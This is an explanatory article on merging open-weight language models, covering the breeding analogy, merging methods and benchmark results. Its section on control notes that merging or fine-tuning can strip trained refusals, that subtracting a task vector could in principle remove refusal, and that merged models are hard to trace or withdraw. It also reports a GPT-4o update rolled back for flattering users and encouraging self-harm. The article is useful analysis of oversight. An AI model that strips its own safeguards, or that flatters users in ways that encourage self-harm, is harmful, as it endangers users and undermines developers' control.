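# Model merging and the recombination of open-weight AI models

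## What model merging is and why it is compared to hybridization

Model merging makes one AI model out of two or more others by combining the numbers stored inside them, usually without further training. People mostly merge models that anyone can download, so the original models often come from people who never worked together. Because a merged model can be merged again, researchers have compared the practice to breeding, and in particular to hybridization, the crossing of distinct populations of living things.

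### Weights and open release

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and predicts the next piece of text. The values it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The finished model's abilities depend on these weights, as does any tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Models in the Qwen3 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, have between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters.

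Developers differ in how much of a model they release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through models that users can reach only by sending requests to the company's computers, to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it on a private machine, study it, change it and share the changed copy. Open-weight models are usually not fully open source, because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and the data.

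Open-weight models are attractive because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a published one lets a hospital, a small company or a speaker of a neglected language start from a model that is already trained. Advanced open-weight models also tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

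### From one base model to a family

People usually adapt a published model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on narrower data, such as legal documents or conversations in one language. The original model is called the base model, and it can have any number of fine-tuned variants.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed such families from the records of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. For example, they found 146 models descended from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, none of which needed IBM's approval. Eighteen came directly from the original. Five of these were fine-tuned versions, and thirteen were quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, yet the family already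 reached five generations when the researchers collected their data.

Every model in the Granite tree has a single parent, whereas merging produces a model with several. Suppose one group fine-tunes a base model on medical notes, another fine-tunes the same base model on Welsh, and a clinic in Cardiff wants medical notes in Welsh. Merging the two fine-tuned models is one of several options for the clinic.

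The clinic could fine-tune the medical model again on Welsh text. This would require the text and computing power, and it could damage the model's medical skill, since new training can overwrite what a model learned before. The clinic could also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It would have both specialist models write thousands of answers, then train a third model to imitate them. This transfers behaviour but not weights, so the three models can have different designs.

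The clinic could also keep the two specialist models separate. In an ensemble, both models process each request and a program combines their predictions, which takes roughly twice as much computing as running one model. Routing needs less computing because it sends each request only to the specialist trained for it, but a Welsh medical note falls under both specialties and the router has to pick one.

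Merging works on the models' weights. In its simplest form, a program averages each number in the medical model with the number in the same position in the Welsh model and writes the result to a new file. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) stresses that a merged model, unlike an ensemble, takes no more computing power to run than one of its parents. The clinic also needs neither group's training data. But averaging may not preserve both skills, so the clinic has to test the merged model for each.

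Averaging two arbitrary models often produces something close to noise. The internal units of a neural network can be reordered, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two networks trained from separate random starts may therefore perform similar functions in different positions, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little and leaves the units in place, so two variants of one base model still correspond position by position. Song and Zheng call this shared starting point the most important single factor in making language models mergeable. It also explains why most merges combine related models.

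### The biological comparison

In biology, a mutation is a change in the genetic material. In asexual reproduction, offspring inherit one parent's genes, apart from any new mutations. Sexual reproduction shuffles the genes of two parents into combinations that neither parent had, a process called recombination. When the parents come from distinct genetic lineages, the offspring is a hybrid.

Laufer and colleagues compare fine-tuning to asexual reproduction, with the changes between parent and child as mutations, and remark in a footnote that merging resembles sexual reproduction with two or more parents. The analogy is imperfect even for fine-tuning. If mutations were random, a fine-tuned model should resemble its parent more than it resembles another model fine-tuned from that parent. But when Laufer and colleagues compared models' public descriptions, including their listed languages, licences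 and tasks, the siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. People who adapt a model tend to push it in similar directions, so the changes are more like selective breeding than random mutation.

In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), the biologist Gilestro takes the comparison much further. He compares retraining from a single parent to asexual reproduction, merging to recombination, and the merged model to a hybrid, then uses the mathematics of population genetics to predict what should happen over many generations. Engineers had already borrowed some of the vocabulary. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025), which describes an automatic search method for good merges, uses the term "crossover", the biologists' word for the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes. It also says that merging is most effective when the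 parents are diverse, which is roughly what plant breeders would expect when crossing plants.

The comparison is useful mainly because recombination can bring together traits that arose separately. In a population that reproduces asexually, two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals cannot end up in the same descendant, so one lineage has to acquire both. Sexual reproduction can combine them in a single generation. If merging works the same way, one model can end up with skills that two groups trained separately, without either group planning it or necessarily knowing about it.

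Merging differs from hybridization in several ways, some of which matter for control. Unlike an animal's offspring, a merged model can inherit what its parents learned during their lives, which for models means training. Genes mostly pass to offspring whole or not at all, but averaging blends every number in the parent models, so a skill that only one parent had may be weakened. A merge can also have five parents, or combine a model with its own ancestor. Because models do not mate, a person, or a program that a person runs, picks the parents and decides whether to keep the result.

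Honeybees are the standard warning about crossing populations that had lived apart. In 1956, researchers in Brazil imported 47 African queens to cross with European bees, hoping for a hybrid better suited to the tropics (Zárate, Lima and colleagues, 2022, *Admixture in Africanized honey bees (Apis mellifera) from Panamá to San Diego*). Swarms escaped the next year. The hybrids defend their nests more fiercely than European bees do. *Selection and hybridization shaped the rapid spread of African honey bee ancestry* (Calfee, Agra and colleagues, 2020) describes how they spread by 300 to 500 kilometres a year, despite largely unsuccessful efforts at control, until they reached climates with winters too cold for them. *Reexamination of honey bee Africanization in Mexico and other regions* found that Mexican hybrids differ more from the African lineage than that lineage differs from two of the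 other three old lineages, although it attributes this to the small number of founders.

The bees show that a cross can produce a lineage that spreads where its makers did not want it. They are weak evidence about software, because bees reproduce and spread on their own, while a merged model spreads when people copy it.

### What "less controllable" means

The worry about merging is that it could combine abilities from several variants while losing the safeguards that developers trained into their weights, such as refusing to help with a weapon. Companies also place filters around their models to screen requests and answers, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch these off. Trained refusal is part of the downloaded model, but it depends on the weights, which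 merging changes.

Models can also lose their safeguards without merging. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they hold that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. Someone who wants an uncensored model, meaning one with its refusals deliberately removed, therefore does not need to merge models. Merging would add to the danger if it stripped safeguards from models whose makers meant to keep them, or if it gave an uncensored model skills that other people had trained. Repeated merging might then produce lineages of such models. This possibility is related to the dispute between Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, and their critic over how close AI is to evolving out of control.

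"Control" is too vague to test, so it helps to break it into four things that someone could check. Each check compares the merged model with its parent models, because a merged model that is hard to control, but no harder than its parents, would give no reason to worry about merging in particular.

Experiments can directly show whether a merged model refuses harmful requests. Researchers give the same set of harmful requests to the merged model and its parents, then compare the harmful-response rate, which is the share of requests each model answers instead of refusing. They also need to test the models' abilities, because a merge that badly damages a model may also damage its refusals, and a model that answers a dangerous question with gibberish is a smaller problem than one that answers it well.

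**Predictability.** To test whether a merged model's behavior can be predicted from its parents, researchers have to take measurements before the merge and compare them with the outcome. Gilestro did this for pairs of small specialist models and found that the more often two parents gave different answers to the same questions, the more accuracy their merged model tended to lose. Disagreement only partly predicted the loss, and the tests covered only puzzles and arithmetic. Whether refusals can be predicted in the same way is a separate question, and the one that matters for control.

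**Traceability** is whether an outsider can find out which models went into a merge. If a parent turns out to have a hidden flaw, traceability determines whether anyone can find the descendants that may carry it. One source of evidence is repository records, which depend on what uploaders choose to write. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that roughly 30% of derivatives have documentation with wording that marks it as automatically generated. When records are missing or wrong, technical methods can be used to infer a model's ancestry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these methods as useful for forensic work, but says that mapping the open-weight ecosystem thoroughly would take large-scale projects.

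A closed model is easier to withdraw than an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then returned to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues record as having more than 3 million downloads a month. A repository can delete its own copy, which deters casual users, but the copies on other people's machines remain.

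Every open-weight model is hard to withdraw once released, so a merged model can't be much harder to withdraw than its parents. But if a host removes a dangerous parent, the models already merged from it remain available. Each keeps a share of the parent's weights, probably under another name, and the host has to trace these models before it can remove them too.

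## How the weights of several models are combined

The merging method determines how large a share of each parent's weights a merged model keeps and which weights that share covers. Most methods apply simple arithmetic to every weight. They rely on the observation that if two models come from the same base, values between their weights usually also produce a working model.

### Why an average can work

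Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the model's errors. Picture a landscape where each location is one setting of the weights and the height is the loss. This landscape has billions of dimensions, one per weight, but a straight line still connects any two models of the same design. The loss along that line shows whether averaging the two models can work.

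Write $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ for the full lists of weights of models A and B. The points on the line are $(1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\alpha=\tfrac12$ gives the plain average. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, use a measure called the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of its two ends:

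$$\max_{\alpha\in[0,1]}\mathcal{L}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)$$

If the loss barrier between two models is close to zero, they lie in one connected low-loss region, often called a basin, and mixtures of them work about as well as the originals. If the barrier is high, their average has a higher loss than either model. The barrier depends on the data used to measure the loss, so two models with a low barrier on medical text may have a high one on Welsh text.

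Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) mapped part of such a landscape in *Model soups*. They fine-tuned two copies of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Then they measured the loss across the plane through the base model and both fine-tuned versions. The loss formed a basin, and none of the three models was at its lowest point.

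Distance is part of the explanation. Song and Zheng give an upper limit on how much an average can lose:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}})-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)\le\tfrac{K}{8}\,\lVert\theta_A-\theta_B\rVert^2$$

Here $K$ limits how sharply the landscape can curve, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two models. Fine-tuning keeps that distance small. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that fine-tuning usually changes a language model's weights by no more than 0.002. When developers continued the original training on large amounts of new text, the changes quickly reached about 0.03. If every weight moved fifteen times as far, the limit would be 225 times as loose.

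The formula only covers the worst case. It doesn't explain why the region around a large language model is broad enough to hold variants trained for unrelated tasks, which Song and Zheng list as an open question. They also report that larger models seem to merge more easily, though there is no agreed explanation for this. Wortsman and colleagues warn that even when models share a base, fine-tuning with a high learning rate, meaning large adjustments at each step, can move a model into a different basin.

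### Matching units in independently trained networks

Two networks that started from separate random weights are also harder to merge because their hidden units can do the same jobs in different orders. Suppose a network takes two positive numbers, x and y, and returns x − y. Its first hidden unit copies x, its second copies y, and the output multiplies them by 1 and −1 before adding them. A second network computes the same result with these units swapped, so its first unit copies y with output weight −1 and its second copies x with output weight 1. If the two networks' weights are averaged, each hidden unit holds half of x plus half of y. Each output weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is zero, so the merged network returns zero for every input.

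The same thing can happen in any layer. A standard layer computes $z_{\ell+1}=\sigma(W_\ell z_\ell+b_\ell)$, where $z_\ell$ is the list of incoming numbers, $W_\ell$ the table of weights, $b_\ell$ a list of offsets and $\sigma$ a simple function that acts on each unit separately. A permutation matrix $P$ reorders the units. The network's behaviour stays exactly the same if the next layer undoes the reordering:

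$$W'_\ell=PW_\ell,\qquad b'_\ell=Pb_\ell,\qquad W'_{\ell+1}=W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}$$

The hidden units in a neural network layer can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the network's output, a property called permutation symmetry. Ainsworth and colleagues calculate that a modest network with three layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ equivalent orderings, compared with roughly $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. Two independent training runs will almost never settle on the same ordering.

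Git Re-Basin reorders the units of one network to match the other before averaging. Ainsworth and colleagues propose three ways to find the order. The first runs both networks on the same data and pairs units that respond alike. The second pairs units with similar weights, which needs no data. Because reordering one layer changes the best order for the next, finding the best match for the whole network is intractable, so this method improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, typically within seconds or minutes. The third worked best but takes the most computation. It uses a training loop to search for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest loss.

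These methods removed the barrier between two independently trained image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. On ImageNet, they lowered the barrier but did not remove it. The researchers also constructed networks that no reordering can connect, so success depends on training as well as network design.

Merging many independently trained networks is harder than merging two. Ainsworth and colleagues repeatedly reorder the neurons of each network to match the average of the others. But *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) notes that this average may be a bad model, because the networks in it do not yet match one another. It proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more computation. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, maps all the networks into a shared ordering without using any one of them as the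 reference.

Models fine-tuned from the same base model don't need their units matched before merging, because fine-tuning leaves the units in place. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) omits matching for this reason. The formulas below all assume models that share a base.

### Averaging and task arithmetic

For $n$ parents, plain averaging is

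$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i$$

Wortsman and colleagues call the result a model soup. One poor model can make the average less accurate, so they also propose a greedy method. It ranks the parents by accuracy on examples set aside for selection and starts with the best. It then adds the others to the average one at a time, keeping each only if accuracy on those examples does not fall. The final soup is at least as accurate as the best parent on those examples, but it may be less accurate on others.

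Averaging treats a model as one undivided list of numbers. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, instead isolate what fine-tuning changed. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights and call the difference a task vector:

$$\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_{\text{base}}$$

A merge then adds the task vectors back to the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i$$

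The scaling factor $\lambda$ sets how strongly the changes apply, and Ilharco and colleagues choose it by testing several values on held-out data. Plain averaging is the special case of task arithmetic where $\lambda=1/n$. A search program can also choose a separate factor for each parent or each layer.

Task vectors also allow subtraction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}-\lambda\tau$$

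Ilharco and colleagues used this on GPT-2 Large, an early language model. They fine-tuned it on highly toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut its toxic output to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary encyclopedia text almost as well as before. By contrast, training the model directly against the toxic comments removed all toxic output but left it unable to predict ordinary text. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered. Subtraction works on any trained behaviour that a task vector captures, which in principle includes refusal.

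Task vectors can be added and subtracted to make use of analogies between tasks. To build a classifier for sketches of lions without any such sketches, Ilharco and colleagues start from the task vector for sketches of dogs ($\tau_C$), add the one for photographs of lions ($\tau_B$) and subtract the one for photographs of dogs ($\tau_A$), which gives $\tau_{\text{new}}=\tau_C+(\tau_B-\tau_A)$. Across tests of this kind, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than the base model's.

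It is not obvious why adding weights should add skills. Ilharco and colleagues noticed that task vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles, so adding one barely moves the model along another, and they suggest that this limits interference. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the merged model's internal features are roughly the sum of the features that each task vector produces alone.

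According to Crisostomi, under standard assumptions a task vector approximates the negative gradient, the direction in which the loss on that task falls fastest. Adding two such vectors would then approximate a training step on both datasets at once. This fits an earlier finding by Ilharco and colleagues that a task vector settles into nearly its final direction early in fine-tuning, and that merges stop improving after a few hundred steps. The approximation should weaken as fine-tuning goes on, because the gradient changes as the model's weights change.

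### A worked example with conflicting changes

Suppose model A is the Cardiff clinic's medical model, model B is the Welsh one, and each has only four weights. The base weights are all zero, so each model's task vector equals its fine-tuned weights: A = (0.8, -0.1, 0.4, 0) and B = (-0.5, 0.6, 0.1, 0.05). Their average is (0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.025). Medical training raised the first weight by 0.8 and Welsh training lowered it by 0.5, so the average leaves it close to its base value, which may suit neither task.

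Song and Zheng distinguish several sources of interference. Two parents can change a weight in opposite directions, as here. One parent's changes can be large enough to swamp the other's. Many small changes may also be irrelevant to the task and add noise when summed. *Resolving Interference (RI)*, by Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, defines interference as how far the merged model's internal representations drift from those of its parents.

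TIES, a method from 2023, deals with conflicts in the three steps that give it its name: trim, elect sign and merge. In the example, trimming keeps only the two largest changes from each parent.

1. **Trim.** Rank each task vector's entries by size, ignoring their signs, keep the largest and set the others to zero. A becomes (0.8, 0, 0.4, 0) and B becomes (-0.5, 0.6, 0, 0).
2. **Elect a sign.** Add the trimmed vectors position by position and take the sign of each total. The totals are 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the first three positions are positive and the fourth has no sign. This is a vote weighted by size: at the first position, A's 0.8 outweighs B's -0.5.
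3. **Merge.** At each position, average only the nonzero entries that have the winning sign. B's -0.5 drops out, and one entry remains at each of the first three positions.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | -0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | -0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Plain average | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| A after trimming | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B after trimming | -0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
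| Total of trimmed entries | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

In symbols, let $\tilde\tau_{i,j}$ be entry $j$ of parent $i$ after trimming, and let $S_j$ be the set of parents whose nonzero entry there has the winning sign. Then

$$\bar\tau_j=\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i\in S_j}\tilde\tau_{i,j},\qquad \theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\bar\tau$$

and $\bar\tau_j=0$ where no entry survives. With $\lambda=1$ the merged weights are (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0). The choice of divisor matters. Hitit and colleagues write the rule with division by the total number of parents, which would give (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0).

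TIES avoids compromise values that suit neither parent, but it can do so by discarding one parent's changes. Model A keeps both of its large changes in full, while A's 0.8 replaces B's -0.5. If the Welsh skill depended on that weight, the merged model may have lost much of it. The method relies on the assumption that large changes matter more than small ones, which is plausible but not always true.

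### Dropping changes at random

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", thins out task vectors without looking at the size of their entries. Yu and colleagues set each entry to zero with probability $p$ and divide every surviving entry by $1-p$:

$$\hat\tau_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p\\[2pt] \tau_j/(1-p) & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}$$

If $p$ is 0.9, about one entry in ten survives, at ten times its original size. The expected value of each entry remains $(1-p)\cdot\tau_j/(1-p)=\tau_j$. The outcome would be erratic with only four weights, but a real layer sums thousands of terms for each output, so the random errors largely cancel.

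Using DARE, Yu and colleagues could remove 90% of the changes that fine-tuning made to language models' weights, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of performance. When they did not rescale the remaining changes, dropping 30% or 40% made results noticeably worse. The base model's weights do not have this redundancy, so performance collapsed when the researchers dropped 10% of the fine-tuned weights themselves instead of the changes. DARE also failed on models with changes of around 0.03, the size that continued training on new text produces.

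Dropping changes helps a merge because the surviving ones rarely overlap. If two parents each keep a tenth of their entries, both keep a given position only about 1% of the time. DARE is usually applied before another method, such as task arithmetic or TIES. With task arithmetic, however, DARE does not change the expected merged weights, so the changes overlap less often but each surviving change is much larger.

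*Language Models are Super Mario* argues that DARE works because it preserves expected values. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) disputes part of that explanation. It argues that random dropping is sufficient to preserve performance but not necessary, and that the product of each weight's change and a term reflecting how strongly the loss responds to that weight is what must remain random. The paper tests this by replacing random dropping with a biased rule that multiplies negative and positive values by different factors, applied first to the changes and then to the products.

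### Methods based on geometry

Averaging has a side effect on length. If two vectors are equally long and at right angles, their average has only 71% of their length. Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, avoids the shrinkage by moving along an arc instead of a straight line. With $\Omega$ as the angle between the two models' weight vectors,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\frac{\theta_A\,\sin\big((1-\alpha)\Omega\big)+\theta_B\,\sin(\alpha\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

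The vectors in the worked example are about 126 degrees apart. Halfway along the arc, SLERP gives roughly (0.33, 0.55, 0.55, 0.06), which has the same proportions as the average but is more than twice as long. SLERP also leaves the conflict over the first weight unresolved.

For real models, SLERP often gives nearly the same result as a plain average. People usually apply it to the weights themselves, layer by layer, and two variants of one base share nearly all of those weights, so the angle between them is small. In *Arcee's MergeKit*, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) merged a medical model with a chat model by both methods, and the scores were within half a percentage point of each other on each of six benchmarks. SLERP can combine only two models at a time.

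In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 50 times, changing only random choices such as the order of the training images. The resulting models all lay about 13.1 units from their common centre. Averaging two of them cut the distance to 9.2 and raised accuracy from 79.7% for a single model to 80.2%. Averaging five cut the distance to 5.6 and raised accuracy to 80.5%. The average of all 50 reached 80.6%.

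Fifty training runs are expensive, so Jang and colleagues estimate the centre from a few models and use the base as an anchor. For $n$ parents, with $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ as their average and $\phi$ as the mean angle between their task vectors in a given layer,

$$t=\frac{n\cos\phi}{1+(n-1)\cos\phi},\qquad \theta_{\text{merged}}=t\,\theta_{\text{avg}}+(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

If two parents' task vectors are 60 degrees apart, $t$ is two thirds, so the merged layer is two thirds the parents' average and one third the base model. At 90 degrees, $t$ is zero and the formula returns the base model. Returning the base makes sense when the parents learned the same task and their disagreements are mostly noise. It makes less sense for a medical model and a Welsh-language one, because task vectors for different skills are normally nearly perpendicular. Hitit and colleagues tried the method on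 language models that others had fine-tuned for various purposes, and the merged weights stayed very close to the base. In the worked example, $t$ is about -2.9, which would put the merged weights on the opposite side of the base from the parents' average.

### Using data to weight the parents

The methods so far need only the files. Others use examples from each task to estimate which weights matter. Fisher merging measures how sensitive a parent's predictions are to each weight and takes a weighted average:

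$$\theta_{\text{merged},j}=\frac{\sum_i F_{i,j}\,\theta_{i,j}}{\sum_i F_{i,j}}$$

Here $F_{i,j}$ is the sensitivity of parent $i$ to weight $j$. If the first weight in the example mattered three times as much to the medical model as to the Welsh one, the merged weight would be (3 × 0.8 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.475, instead of the plain average of 0.15. Another method, RegMean, chooses each layer's weights so that the layer's outputs match the parents' outputs as closely as possible.

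Eliasof (2026), in *CrossMean*, writes many of these methods as versions of one equation. For each layer,

$$W^{\top}=\Big(\sum_i M_i\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i N_i W_i^{\top}\Big)$$

where $W_i$ holds parent $i$'s weights and the matrices $M_i$ and $N_i$ determine how much they count. For plain averaging both are the identity matrix, so every parent counts equally. TIES uses a mask over the task vectors, Fisher merging uses sensitivities, and RegMean uses statistics about the numbers that enter the layer.

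Eliasof also identifies a flaw in RegMean, which collects those statistics by running each parent separately. In the merged model, a layer receives its input from earlier layers that the merge has already changed, and the mismatch can grow from layer to layer. CrossMean therefore fits each layer to turn the altered input into the output the parent would have produced. It improved on RegMean for image models and for BERT, a 2018 language model far smaller than current chatbots.

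Other recent work looks for structure in the task vectors. Crisostomi treats each layer's changes as a table and shows that a few underlying patterns can reproduce most of it. This makes task vectors easier to compress, and a program can separate the patterns of different tasks before combining them. Song and Zheng describe a broader shift from one fixed rule for all weights to rules that adapt to each layer, as well as efforts to build merging into training. For language models, though, these more complex methods have not clearly outperformed plain task arithmetic.

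Merging methods that need data are less convenient for models from public repositories, because uploaders often publish the weights without the training examples. Anyone merging such models has to find suitable examples elsewhere or use a method that needs only the weights.

### Stacking layers and keeping parents separate

Some merges copy whole layers from several models and stack them into a deeper one, without doing arithmetic on the weights. For example, stacking the first 24 layers of one 32-layer model and the last 24 of another gives a 48-layer model. Hobbyists call this frankenmerging. Goddard and colleagues report that it produced Goliath-120b, a popular open-weight model, and that it was the first step in building SOLAR-10.7B. Where layers from different models meet, the upper layers were not trained on the output of the layers now below them, so the merged model may need further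 training. It also needs more memory and compute to run than a parent model of normal depth.

Routing avoids interference by keeping the parent models separate, but it requires storing every specialist. The specialists take less space if they are LoRA adapters, which can all share one copy of the base model. Each adapter is a small set of added weights that holds a fine-tuned skill while the base model stays fixed.

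In one intermediate design, the mixture-of-experts model, a router inside the network sends each piece of text to a few of several parallel blocks. A script by Goddard and colleagues builds such a model from ordinary ones. The script can set up the router using sample prompts for each specialty, or start it at random and leave it to later training. Another intermediate design, Crisostomi's MASS method, selects the patterns in the task vectors that are relevant to each input.

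If one specialist behind a router turns out to be dangerous, the operator can delete it and leave the others unchanged. If the models' weights are averaged instead, there is no separate part to delete. Someone with the dangerous parent's exact weights, the base model and the merging recipe could subtract that parent's contribution, but someone with only the merged file cannot.

### What a merge requires

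Training a large model takes many specialised processors called GPUs. Merging mostly consists of reading weights from storage, adding or scaling them and writing the result, which an ordinary processor can do. Yu and colleagues merged their models without GPUs. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, so averaging two such models means reading about 28 gigabytes and writing about 14. Methods that use task vectors must also read the base model.

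MergeKit, the free toolkit that Goddard and colleagues built at the company Arcee, also keeps memory use low. It breaks a merge into small operations, loads only the weights required for each one, and discards intermediate results once it has finished with them. A laptop with no GPU can therefore merge models that are too large to fit in its memory.

MergeKit merges models according to a short text file, so the user does not have to write code. The file names the parents, the method and settings such as $\lambda$, which can differ between layers. Other people can copy the file, change a parent or a setting, and run it again. A web version performs the merge on a rented GPU and uploads the finished model to Hugging Face. By 2024, according to Goddard and colleagues, people had used the toolkit to merge thousands of models.

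Testing the quality of a merged model takes more computation than making it, because testing means running the model on many questions. Merging doesn't require this test, so a person can publish a merged model without ever running it.

### Merging across designs

Every formula in this section combines weights that occupy the same position in each model. If one model has more layers than another, or wider ones, some of its weights have no counterpart. Reordering units cannot fix this, because it doesn't change how many there are.

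Goddard and colleagues describe two ways to combine models with different designs. CALM adds connections that let one model use another's internal representations, and FuseLLM trains a model to reproduce the combined predictions of several others. Both need additional training, so Goddard and colleagues do not strictly count them as merging. Song and Zheng still treat merging across designs as an open problem in 2026, partly because the existing theory assumes that the models share one design.

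## Tests of whether merged models outperform their parents

According to Song and Zheng, merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, with abilities beyond those of individual fine-tuned versions. Such a claim can mean three things. For the Cardiff clinic, merging might produce one model that handles both medicine and Welsh, though perhaps each slightly less well than the model specialized in it. The merged model might have a higher average score across medical and Welsh tests than either specialized model. Or it might solve problems that neither specialized model can solve in any number of attempts.

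Experiments provide good evidence that merged models can combine their parents' skills, mixed evidence that they score higher on average, and very little evidence that they gain new abilities. New abilities would matter most for control, because testing the parents would not reveal them.

### Combining skills that developers trained separately

Researchers test whether a merged model has kept its parents' skills by comparing it on each task with the parent trained for that task. They call the shortfall the merge penalty.

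Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, measured this penalty across 384 merges. They used PaLM-2, a family of Google language models, in four sizes from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters. At each size they trained eight specialists, for tasks such as summarizing articles and judging whether a review is positive, and merged between two and eight of them. They trained one set of specialists from the base model and another from a version already trained to follow instructions. They divided each merged model's score on a task by the score of the specialist for that task, so 1 means no penalty.

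The starting model made a large difference. When 8-billion-parameter specialists were trained from the plain base, the merged model's score fell from 0.66 with two parents to 0.39 with eight, but it fell only from 0.91 to 0.86 when they were trained from the instruction-following version. Larger models generally merged better, and the largest instruction-following ones nearly matched their specialists. At that size, the four merging methods performed about equally well.

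Yadav and colleagues also tested merged models on tasks that none of the specialists had trained on, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Merged models usually beat their base model on these tasks. Merges of more than six large instruction-following specialists also beat a single model trained on all eight original tasks. On the specialists' own tasks, however, merged models often did worse than the specialists.

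PaLM-2 dates from 2023, and the tasks were easy by current standards. More recent evidence comes from companies that merge specialists to build their products. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, did this. Separate teams started from one model that could already follow instructions and trained specialists in areas such as code, mathematics and safety. Cohere then took a weighted average of the specialists, searching for good weights while tracking about 500 measures of performance. More complex methods did no better. The merged model, with 111 billion parameters, scored on average 1.8% below the specialists, with the largest drop in coding.

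Cohere could also change the specialists to suit the merge. It found that even a difference in answer format could make one specialist damage another's performance, so it added some data from other fields to each specialist's training. After merging, a short round of training brought many scores up to or above the specialists' level. Cohere then trained the model on human preferences, which raised its win rate against GPT-4o on coding questions, as judged by humans, from 30% to 46.8%. Much of the released model's quality therefore came from training that someone merging two downloaded models may well skip.

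Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) report a similar project at the Russian company T-Tech in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*. They trained three specialists from one 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model: one for general requests, one for following detailed instructions and one for function calling (writing correct commands to other software). They merged the last two with SLERP, then merged the result with the general specialist. The final model handles 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications.

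The table compares the merged model with the relevant specialist on each test. The last column is the share of the specialist's improvement that the merged model kept.

| Test | Before specialist training | Specialist | Merged model | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests, public Russian test | 92.5 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 51% |
| General requests, company test | 66.0 | 70.7 | 69.6 | 75% |
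| Following instructions in Russian | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 30% |
| Function calling in English | 68.6 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 100% |
| Function calling in Russian | 58.2 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 91% |

The merged model kept nearly all of the function-calling skill but less than a third of the improvement in following instructions. Adding the function-calling specialist last instead of the general one lowered the average score on the company test from 69.0 to 65.1. Tsymboi and colleagues also trained one model for all three purposes at once. It did worse than the merged model at following instructions and function calling, and matched it only when they started from the general specialist and used 1.7 times as much training.

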